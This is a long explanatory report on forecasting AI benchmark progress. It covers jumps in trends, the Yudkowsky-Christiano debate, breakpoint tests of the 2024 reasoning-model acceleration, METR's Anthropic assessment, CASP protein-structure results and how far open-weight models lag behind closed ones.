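| 99.9% (Provider Adapter harness) | About 8 months early | More than 5 months early |

The lower row comes from a second test that ARC Prize reported on the same day. Its harness used features designed by OpenAI to control which parts of a long game the model can still see. For a fair comparison, ARC Prize uses the score on its own Standard harness, which is the same for every provider. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the 32.5 points separating Astra from Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that the two Astra scores don't show a gain over time. A forecaster would also need Opus 5's score with an equally well-tailored harness before treating 99.9%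 as a new point in the series.

The three like-for-like records cover less than six months and come from two companies' general-purpose models. They can't show whether the rise came from one new training method or from several improvements at once.

### Crowded fields and thresholds

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, disagree about how often to expect jumps. Their main exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is about whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly, but much of it concerns when technical trends break.

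Christiano expects smooth progress wherever many well-funded groups compete. If an easy improvement is valuable, someone has probably made it already, so the leaders must work hard for each further gain. Large jumps happen mostly in neglected fields, when a big laboratory arrives and spends far more than anyone before it. His example is computer Go, where a single programmer could hold the record before DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players.

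In another transcript, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discuss how far DeepMind's Go programs ran ahead of the trend. Christiano first measured the lead in stones, the unit players use for handicaps. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and he estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

Yudkowsky objected that someone might have chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the record look smooth, and that Elo was the obvious measure. When Christiano redid the calculation in Elo, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaZero was 11 years early. He lowered this to about ten years after adjusting for AlphaZero's greater computing power and for the tendency of games between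 versions of the same program to exaggerate differences. Elo has no maximum, so it could show a jump large enough to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Yudkowsky argues that a small technical change can have a very large effect if it crosses a threshold. His most frequent example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. In his view, the small remaining difference let abilities that had evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes extend to building nuclear plants. He therefore rejects the assumption that a precursor with most of the final technology must already have a sizeable share of its effect. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness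 to rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky also mentions a nuclear reactor as an example of a threshold. If each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 rounds, the number of neutrons has fallen to less than 1/20,000 of the original in the first case and grown about 22,000-fold in the second. He also doubts that investors cover a field densely enough to find every promising approach early.

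Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss AlphaFold 2 in their exchange, but neither estimates its lead in years. Yudkowsky says that the first AlphaFold foreshadowed it, but that only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure. He thinks it shocked the field because only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing ideas in one system. Christiano replies that he doesn't know what AlphaFold 2 is good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guesses that its value is fairly small. He would be surprised by research that produced something worth far more than it cost, but even a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case someone had picked for its success.

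The first AlphaFold fits Christiano's account well, since a large company had entered a field of academic groups. AlphaFold 2 is harder for him to explain, because by 2020 DeepMind was no longer new to the field and other groups had learned from its first method, yet it pulled further ahead. He could answer that the field was still effectively uncrowded because no competitor matched DeepMind's spending. But after almost any jump, one can define the field narrowly enough that the winner seems to have had no competitors. To test his view properly, someone would have to specify the field and its funding before the result came in.

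AlphaFold 2 supports Yudkowsky mainly as an example of a threshold in usefulness. Its score for the overall fold was about two years ahead of the trend, a substantial jump but far smaller than the reactor's. Yet biologists went from having predictions they could rarely rely on to having many that rivalled measured structures.

The historical survey gives each side some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else she studied. Some of those features weren't central to the product's purpose, so people may have worked on them less steadily, which would fit Christiano's account. She leaves open whether trends are smoother when people try harder to improve them.

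Her account of transatlantic flight fits Yudkowsky's view better. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. The speed and range of aeroplanes then improved step by step for years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. When one did in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

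A forecaster who had followed both quantities could have expected that jump. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, whose speed was rising faster than aircraft speed well before they could cross an ocean. Benchmark forecasters can do the same by tracking intermediate steps, such as contact precision in CASP, as well as the final score.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing the dispute, complains that both men trade analogies. It lists nuclear weapons, AlphaGo and AlphaFold among Yudkowsky's examples, and chess engines, computers and ships among Christiano's. Either side can find examples that fit its view because there are so many technologies to choose from.

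Yudkowsky and Christiano found one future test on which their forecasts differed. In the comments under their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% that an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano started below 4% and later went up to about 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score. The result counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but it should only double the odds one gives to his view over Christiano's, because 16% is twice 8%. It is also a poor test of abruptness, because DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier.

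### Researchers can smooth the curve themselves

Benchmark progress may look smooth partly because of when researchers choose to stop. Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that they often improve a system until it beats the record and then publish. His example is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. He considers it a large advance because removing it from later networks would badly hurt their performance. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%, with five guesses allowed per image.

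Other factors could also explain such a small improvement. An error rate below 5% left little room for further gains, and some of ImageNet's labels were wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) also mainly claimed faster training, matching an earlier network's accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. A forecaster who tracked the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy would have seen a large improvement in the same year that the accuracy record barely moved.

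Greenblatt concludes that smooth benchmark trends are a poor guide to periods when researchers' incentives are different. One commenter on his post objects that the incentives may not change much, because many people will still be competing for small improvements to a mature technology, a view close to Christiano's. Another commenter accepts that incentives produce the intermediate points on the curve but doubts that this makes an abrupt final step towards human-level AI any less likely.

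Researchers have an incentive to stop just above the record only if they can see the record while they work. A public leaderboard shows it to them, but CASP groups submit their predictions before anyone knows the scores, so they have no obvious stopping point. Each CASP round also reports two years of work at once. Progress on CASP could therefore look more abrupt than progress on ImageNet even if the methods improved equally steadily.

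Companies that build language models also distort the trend by choosing when to release them. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted that the usefulness of AI coding tools would rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". If two companies improve at the same rate, but one releases a model every month and the other once a year, the second company's curve will have larger steps. A single large step is therefore weak evidence of a new method.

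## What should a forecaster do with a trend after a jump?

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in four consecutive years are 30, 35, 40 and 65. Continuing the old trend would have given 45 in the fourth year, so the jump put the field 20 points ahead, or four years at the old rate. Later scores could follow very different paths, all consistent with these four.

The progress may have come early, with someone finding at once what the field would otherwise have found over the next four years. In that case, the record stays at 65 until the old trend catches up. The jump may instead have been a level shift, after which progress continues at 5 points a year from the higher score. Or it may have been a slope change, after which progress continues at 25 points a year.

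| Reading of the jump | Score 1 year later | Score 2 years later | Time to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress came early | 65 | 65 | 9 years |
| Level shift | 70 | 75 | 5 years |
| Slope change | 90 | 100 (reached after 1.4 years) | 1 year |

### What separates the readings

More scores will eventually show which explanation is right, but slowly. With 100 new questions a year, the difference between two scores has a standard error of six or seven points from chance alone. One more score would usually be enough to detect a slope change this steep, but distinguishing early progress from a level shift would take about three years, by which time the two predictions would be 15 points apart.

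Even that doesn't work near a test's ceiling. Experimental error would have stopped any method at the level where CASP scores plateaued after AlphaFold 2, so the plateau fits all three readings, even though it looks like progress that came early.

Rival groups' results may provide evidence sooner. If those groups speed up too, the cause is probably something they can all use, such as a published method or cheaper computing. If only the leader has sped up, the record may stall once that group runs out of ideas.

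The forecaster can also ask how much further the new method can be scaled up. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its computing for a new kind of training and multiplies that amount by ten every year. After two years, the new training would use as much computing as the developer originally had in total, and from then on it could grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing. A forecaster who knew the 1% figure could predict the slowdown before it appeared in benchmark scores.

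Spending matters for a similar reason. If a group triples its budget in the year of a jump, the extra money may explain much of the gain. If so, the new rate will last only while the budget keeps growing. Where costs are public, comparing old and new systems at equal cost helps separate the effect of spending from other improvements.

### The break of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on several measures seems to have sped up in the same year. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster. It also estimates that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

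METR's doubling times depend on the tasks as well as the starting date. The table compares them, in days, before and after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026:

| Models in the fit | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 196-day figure already includes the fast years, so the table understates the contrast between early and late progress. But part of the contrast comes from the change of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. On the old tasks, progress still looks faster after 2024, but by a smaller margin.

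These figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, which would change them only slightly. Horizons doubled about six times between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would remove about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time by about 6%.

### How to test for a breakpoint

The usual test compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

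score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Before the date T the last term is zero, and the score rises at the rate b. After T it rises at b + c. The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line back. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra freedom. One common charge is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

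Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of values the fit can adjust. The curve with the lower BIC is the better choice. METR's January series had 11 record-setting models, so the two extra values, c and T, add 2 × ln 11, or 4.8, to the bent line's BIC. The bent line therefore has the lower BIC only if it reduces RSS by more than 35%.

Even this penalty can be too small if the analyst searches for the best T, because each date tried is another chance to find a bend that isn't real. If a test at one date fixed in advance has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they aren't independent, and the real figure is below 40% but still well above 5%. An analyst who picks the date by eye from a graph has also searched many dates, without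 recording how many.

To check whether noise alone could explain a bend, a forecaster can simulate thousands of straight trends with realistic noise, run the whole search for a bend on each, and count how often it finds one as strong as the one in the real data. A better check is to write down the date of the bend and wait for new scores to test it.

A date found by searching the data is also weak evidence about what caused the change. Epoch AI's two dates are six months apart, and the earlier one is five months before the first reasoning model went on sale.

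### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) relies mainly on prediction instead. Epoch AI backtested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a fixed date, to see how well each predicted the next six months. It ran these backtests on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

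On the first three, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so this jump changed both the level and the slope of the trend. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Progress there may never have sped up, but the index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to reveal a modest speedup.

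Splitting the trend by type of model avoids a search for the best date, since the dates come from product releases. But this isn't a blind forecast, because Epoch AI's researchers chose the curves after seeing the whole series, and nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a line for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual metrics, so the team doesn't commit to a precise rate.

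An update with data to 1 September 2026 gives 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The tables Epoch AI published with it let a reader test the three readings on real scores. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3, 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If that progress had only come early, the record would have stayed near 137 until about June 2025, but it reached 147 in April 2025. A level shift alone would have brought the record to about 148 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the slope clearly changed on this index.

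The old slope is less certain than the new one. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models begins with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later, the record was 126.5. Over the following year, the record for non-reasoning models alone rose 11 points to 137.6. GPT-4 may itself have been ahead of the trend, and the rest of the field may have needed a year to catch up. If so, a line that starts from GPT-4 is too flat, and the 2024 break was smaller than the slopes of 6 and 14 suggest.

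These endpoints come from a finished table, so they have the same weakness as a breakpoint picked by eye, and the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. Still, they are evidence against attributing the whole speed-up to reasoning models. Epoch AI itself lists three changes that came within a few months of one another. Developers used more computing power for each answer, they used more reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success), and their models began writing out their reasoning. We can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

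### Is the bend in the scale or in the models?

A bend in the trend can also come from the measuring scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

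Models crossed that easy stretch at about the time of the supposed break. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 86 days. The next step, to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, was entirely on the harder stretch and took 113 days per doubling, or up to 130 after METR's correction. The comparison is rough, with only three models and wide intervals around each, but it suggests that the scale made the 2024 burst look larger than it was and doesn't fully explain it, because a doubling time of 130 days is still much shorter than 196.

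Errors in the human times seem to be a smaller worry for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or none had completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

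The choice of subjects is a more serious limitation. The three series that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking makes these subjects well suited to both benchmarks and reinforcement learning. Developers could therefore have sped up the skills that benchmarks measure best while other skills improved at the old rate.

METR tried to look beyond such tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's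 staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at such tasks, but not that they are improving slowly, because nobody has a series of judgement scores from before 2024 to compare them with.

### Has the faster rate lasted?

The ECI's faster growth continued through mid-2026 but did not speed up further. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 during the following 12 weeks, but the record had stood still for even longer in early 2025.

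In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and found evidence of a further increase. Their main result was that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi quotes this result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post whose title refers to recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors).

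According to thezvi, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue for a level shift at Claude Mythos, meaning a single step up with the same slope before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. But outsiders can't test those models, so they have to take the decisive data points on trust.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR also examined the causes of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in computing. More staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the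 evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him saying "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

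Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough estimate of how much of Anthropic's recent gain came from catching up with other companies. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, Anthropic's best score rose 12.5 points, or 23 points a year, compared with about 14 a year over the previous year and a half. Anthropic was 3 points behind the record at the time of Opus 4.5, so catching up accounts for about a quarter of the gain. Over the same months, the record for all companies rose at 17 points a year, only a little above its trend. A forecaster of the overall record should therefore not simply multiply its slope by 1.9.

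Companies' records of real work offer a check outside benchmarks, though they cover only a short period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under the simplest version of METR's formula, the odds of success grow in proportion to the time horizon. The odds rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, which implies that the time horizon doubled every four to five months. That falls between METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

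The result depends on the success rate used. Naam finds that the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Neither calculation can show whether the trend in real work broke in 2024, because OpenAI's figures begin in 2026.

### Putting the next jump into a forecast

The simplest precaution is to widen the interval. Epoch AI's trend gives an ECI of about 170 for the next record-setting model on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4. That interval covers errors in the scores, uncertainty about the slope and the scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the line continues.

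If progress after Fable 5 had instead fallen back to the old rate of 6 points a year, the January score would be about 166. If the whole field had sped up 1.9-fold, it would be about 178. Both are just outside the interval, so ignoring a change of slope does little harm over seven months. A year later, the two scores would be more than 30 points apart. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's report had led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, thezvi warns that small differences in acceleration can move those dates a great deal.

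A forecaster can also give jumps an explicit probability. Just before the jump in the first example, the score was 40 and rising by 5 a year, so without a jump it would reach 65 in five years. If each year also has a 10% chance of a level shift worth 10 points, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The most likely score is still 65, but there is a 33% chance of exactly one jump and a score of 75, and an 8% chance of two or more and a score of at least 85. The average rises only to 70, so including jumps mostly raises the upper end of the interval.

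The 10% is an assumption. Grace's figure of 1.4% of new data points can't replace it, because that figure covers only jumps worth more than a century of progress. A slope fitted across years that contain jumps, like AlQuraishi's in 2018, already includes their average effect, so adding jumps to the forecast separately would count them twice.

A mixture of curves is the natural tool after a jump. The forecaster gives each reading of the jump a weight, say 20% for early progress, 50% for a level shift and 30% for a slope change. These weights should be based on the evidence about rivals, unused room and spending. In the example, the average forecast for the next year is 75, which matches none of the three readings' forecasts. Reporting each outcome with its weight is therefore more useful than reporting the average.

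The forecaster then updates the weights with each new score. Suppose the next score is 72, and each reading's predictions are typically off by 5 points. The forecaster multiplies each reading's weight by the probability of a 72 under that reading, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The weight on the level shift rises to 86%, the weight on early progress falls to 14%, and the weight on the slope change falls to nearly zero.

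That last result is too confident because the mixture allowed only one new slope, 25 points a year, based on a single jump. A change to 10 points a year would have predicted 75 and remained quite plausible. A usable mixture needs a range of slopes, including some below the old one in case the new method has little room for further improvement. The date for reaching 90 also stays uncertain for longer than the next score, since a slope of 10 gets there two and a half years after the jump and a slope of 5 takes five years.

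## How long do leaders stay ahead?

A trajectory shows when someone first reached a score, but many forecasts depend on when others will reach it. A biologist may want to know when an ordinary laboratory will predict structures as well as the best one does now. A security agency may want to know how soon anyone with a rented server will have an ability that only one AI company has today. Answering either question requires estimating how far the followers are behind the leader and whether that gap is changing.

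### Points, months and time at the top

The simplest measure of a lead is the gap in points, which is the leader's score minus the follower's. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it. Tenure is how long a leader holds the record before another system beats it.

The gap in points is misleading near a test's ceiling. Suppose the leader scores 90% and its nearest rival 70%, and two years later they score 97% and 90%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 7, but the rival's score only matches the leader's from two years earlier.

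| Measure of the gap | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 20 | 7 |
| Log-odds | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Rival's errors for each of the leader's | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Log-odds, if the real ceiling is 98% | 1.50 | 2.15 |

Measured in percentage points, the rival seems to have nearly caught up. In log-odds, the two are almost as far apart as before, and the rival now makes slightly more errors than before for each one the leader makes. If faulty questions limit every score to 98%, the leader has pulled away, because it has one point left to gain and its rival has eight. A forecaster who doesn't know the exact maximum score can't tell which of these is right.

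The lag avoids this problem because it compares the same score at two dates. The rival needed at least two years to match the leader's 90%, wherever the ceiling is. But a lag describes only one score, and the leader may now score much higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes each leading open-weight (downloadable) model, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and measures the lag as the time between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. That matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

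Nobody could know in June how long Fable 5's score would go unmatched. A lag can be measured only after a follower catches up, so an average of known lags leaves out every lead that hasn't ended. Suppose followers have matched three of a leader's scores after 3, 4 and 5 months, while two others have gone unmatched for 6 and 8 months so far. The known lags average 4 months, but the average over all five scores will be at least 5.2 months.

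The gap in points can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. Growth in the ECI record sped up in 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. A follower that stayed three months behind throughout would have gone from 2 points behind to almost 4.

### Two margins at CASP

In 2018, AlphaFold's lead over Yang Zhang's group was clear but not enormous. By AlQuraishi's estimates, it was about 0.8 of an average round's gain, or a little over a year and a half of progress. AlQuraishi recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that AlphaFold did best on only a third of the targets. Even that was unusual, because the top groups, especially Zhang's and David Baker's at the University of Washington, had often finished almost tied.

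In 2020 AlphaFold 2 beat the runner-up, Baker's group, by a much larger margin. AlQuraishi plotted AlphaFold 2's scores against the next-best method's, protein by protein. AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 on some proteins where the other method scored about 20, which is no better than a random model. Where the other method scored in the mid-80s, AlphaFold 2 sometimes passed 95.

AlQuraishi counts AlphaFold 2 as the best on 88 of 97 targets, which leaves nine for other groups. The organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, write that another group got a higher GDT_TS on only four. Missing entries probably explain most of the difference. AlphaFold 2 made 93 predictions, so it seems to have had no entry for four of the 97 targets. That leaves five defeats, one more than the organisers report. A tie could explain the extra defeat, as could the slightly different totals, since the organisers scored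 96 units, not 97.

CASP's official rankings can't settle how large a margin was, because they use z-scores. For each target,

z = (group's score − average of all groups) / standard deviation of all groups

CASP's *Multimer Predictions Analysis*, the 2024 ranking for protein complexes, adds up z-scores on six measures of accuracy. A group that scores 84 where the others average 60, with a standard deviation of 12, gets a z-score of 2. So does a group that scores 97 where the others average 95, with a standard deviation of 1. The ranking shows who won in both cases, but not that the first winner was 24 points above the average and the second only 2.

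CASP also measures lags only coarsely, because its rounds are two years apart. In 2020, other groups' automatic servers roughly matched the best scores from 2018, so they lagged the first AlphaFold by about two years at most. They might have caught up after six months, but there was no round in 2019 to test them. For the same reason, no CASP leader can have a measured tenure shorter than two years.

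### After the winner's program became public

DeepMind was more open about its first system than about its second. In 2018 it gave two talks with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away, and its researchers answered questions freely at a poster session. Its 2020 talk contained almost no detail, and AlQuraishi criticised the company for falling short of academic standards. Baker's group built its own system, RoseTTAFold, on similar ideas and published it in July 2021. DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 the same month, which let other groups match its performance on single proteins by using that code.

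The Decoder's *CASP15* reports that DeepMind didn't enter the 2022 round, but the most successful entrants had built its program, AlphaFold, into their own systems. They made moderate gains on single proteins, where Moult said accuracy was already so high that it was hard to improve. They gained much more on protein complexes, for which several teams had modified AlphaFold. Methods based on language models, such as Meta's ESMFold, were well behind.

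AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024, during the CASP16 round. DeepMind did not release the trained weights at first, but groups could run the program through its website, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that many integrated it effectively. They adopted it within weeks, too short a delay for a contest held every two years to measure. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that most groups predicting complexes used either AlphaFold 3 or AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier version for complexes, as their core program. They tried to improve on it by choosing better sequence alignments and by modelling parts of a chain instead of the whole.

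These entries used such similar methods that the gaps between them mostly reflected how well each group had tuned those methods. Scores near the ceiling narrowed the gaps further. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, find barely any room left to improve the predicted backbones of single proteins.

For the 2026 round, CASP's organisers also arranged for groups to share models of protein complexes. After a first stage of modelling, groups learned how many copies of each chain a complex contained, and a team called MassiveFold gave everyone large sets of AlphaFold-based models. A group with little computing power could then compete by picking good models from these sets.

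The results came out around the conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in predicting single proteins, the number of copies of each chain, and complexes, both overall and in the new category of immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer and selects among their candidate structures.

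Mao and Yang rely on the supercomputing centre's own account and give no margins, so the win could be tiny or large. The team led on complexes in the first stage, before MassiveFold's models were available, so its success there didn't depend on them. But a system that combines several programs is more likely to win narrowly than by a wide margin, unless the programs fail on very different proteins.

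DeepMind led for two rounds and then stopped competing, but its method was still at the core of the leading entries in 2024, two rounds after it won. A forecaster who tracked only which groups won would conclude that the lead had changed hands and miss that the new leaders were mostly running DeepMind's program.

### How far behind are open models?

In general AI, the most closely followed gap is between closed models and open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, made with different tests:

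| Comparison | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Models that run on a consumer graphics card, several measures | August 2025 | A year or less |
| ECI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| ECI, since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Assembling IKEA furniture from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Version of the ECI for cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The furniture and cyber tests measure narrower skills than the general index, so the last four rows shouldn't be read as a steadily growing lag. Even the two general estimates are hard to compare, because the size of a point changed between them. Epoch AI put the gap at around 7 points in 2025 and 8 points in 2026. In 2025, it described 7 points as similar to the distance from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the 2026 table.

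The 2026 figures also seem inconsistent. At about 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of more than six months, not four. This is partly because the record score for closed models rises in steps. The first closed model to reach an open model's score has usually exceeded it, and the excess adds to the gap in points but not to the lag.

GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, is 6.9 months behind on Epoch AI's ECI. It scores 152.7, a level that closed models first reached with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The uncertainty in GLM-5.2's score affects the lag even more than the choice of index does. At the bottom of its interval, 149.0, it would match GPT-5 from ten months earlier. At the top, 159.7, it would be less than two months behind GPT-5.5 Pro. A change in lag from three months to four is small compared with that range, although averaging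 over several models reduces the noise.

The lag between open and closed models seems to have fallen since 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came out only four months after o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up.

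Leaked test questions could make open models look closer to the leaders than they are if the leaks mostly inflate weaker models' scores, as happened on the arithmetic test GSM8k. The ECI uses both public and private tests, so some of this bias could affect its four-month figure.

A forecaster can estimate when other models will match a leader's score by adding the lag to the date of that score. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 161 on the ECI in April 2026. An open model would match it in August if the lag is four months, or in November if it is seven. A model that runs on a home computer would do so by about April 2027 if the one-year estimate still holds.

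How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leaders are improving and whether the follower is already good enough for the task in question. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and at that average pace a seven-month lag equals about 36 points. But defenders gain little from the leader's margin if the follower can already do what they are worried about. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

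### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

That sounds like fierce competition, but the count is of models, not companies. If a single company without rivals released a better model every seven weeks, the median tenure would also be seven weeks. The scores Epoch AI published with its count, in the summer of 2026, show how much this matters:

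| Leading model | Company | Took the lead | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Not yet overtaken |

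The six completed stays at the top lasted a median of six and a half weeks, close to the figure for the whole period. Yet on these scores OpenAI led for all but 23 days, and most of the changes at the top were one OpenAI model replacing another.

OpenAI's lead was still fragile, because the margins were often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6 and beat it by 0.3 points. If Claude Opus 4.6 had scored higher, Anthropic would have led for the next four weeks. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 points, which put it in the lead for two weeks between February and March. In the later table, it has 155.1 points and never led.

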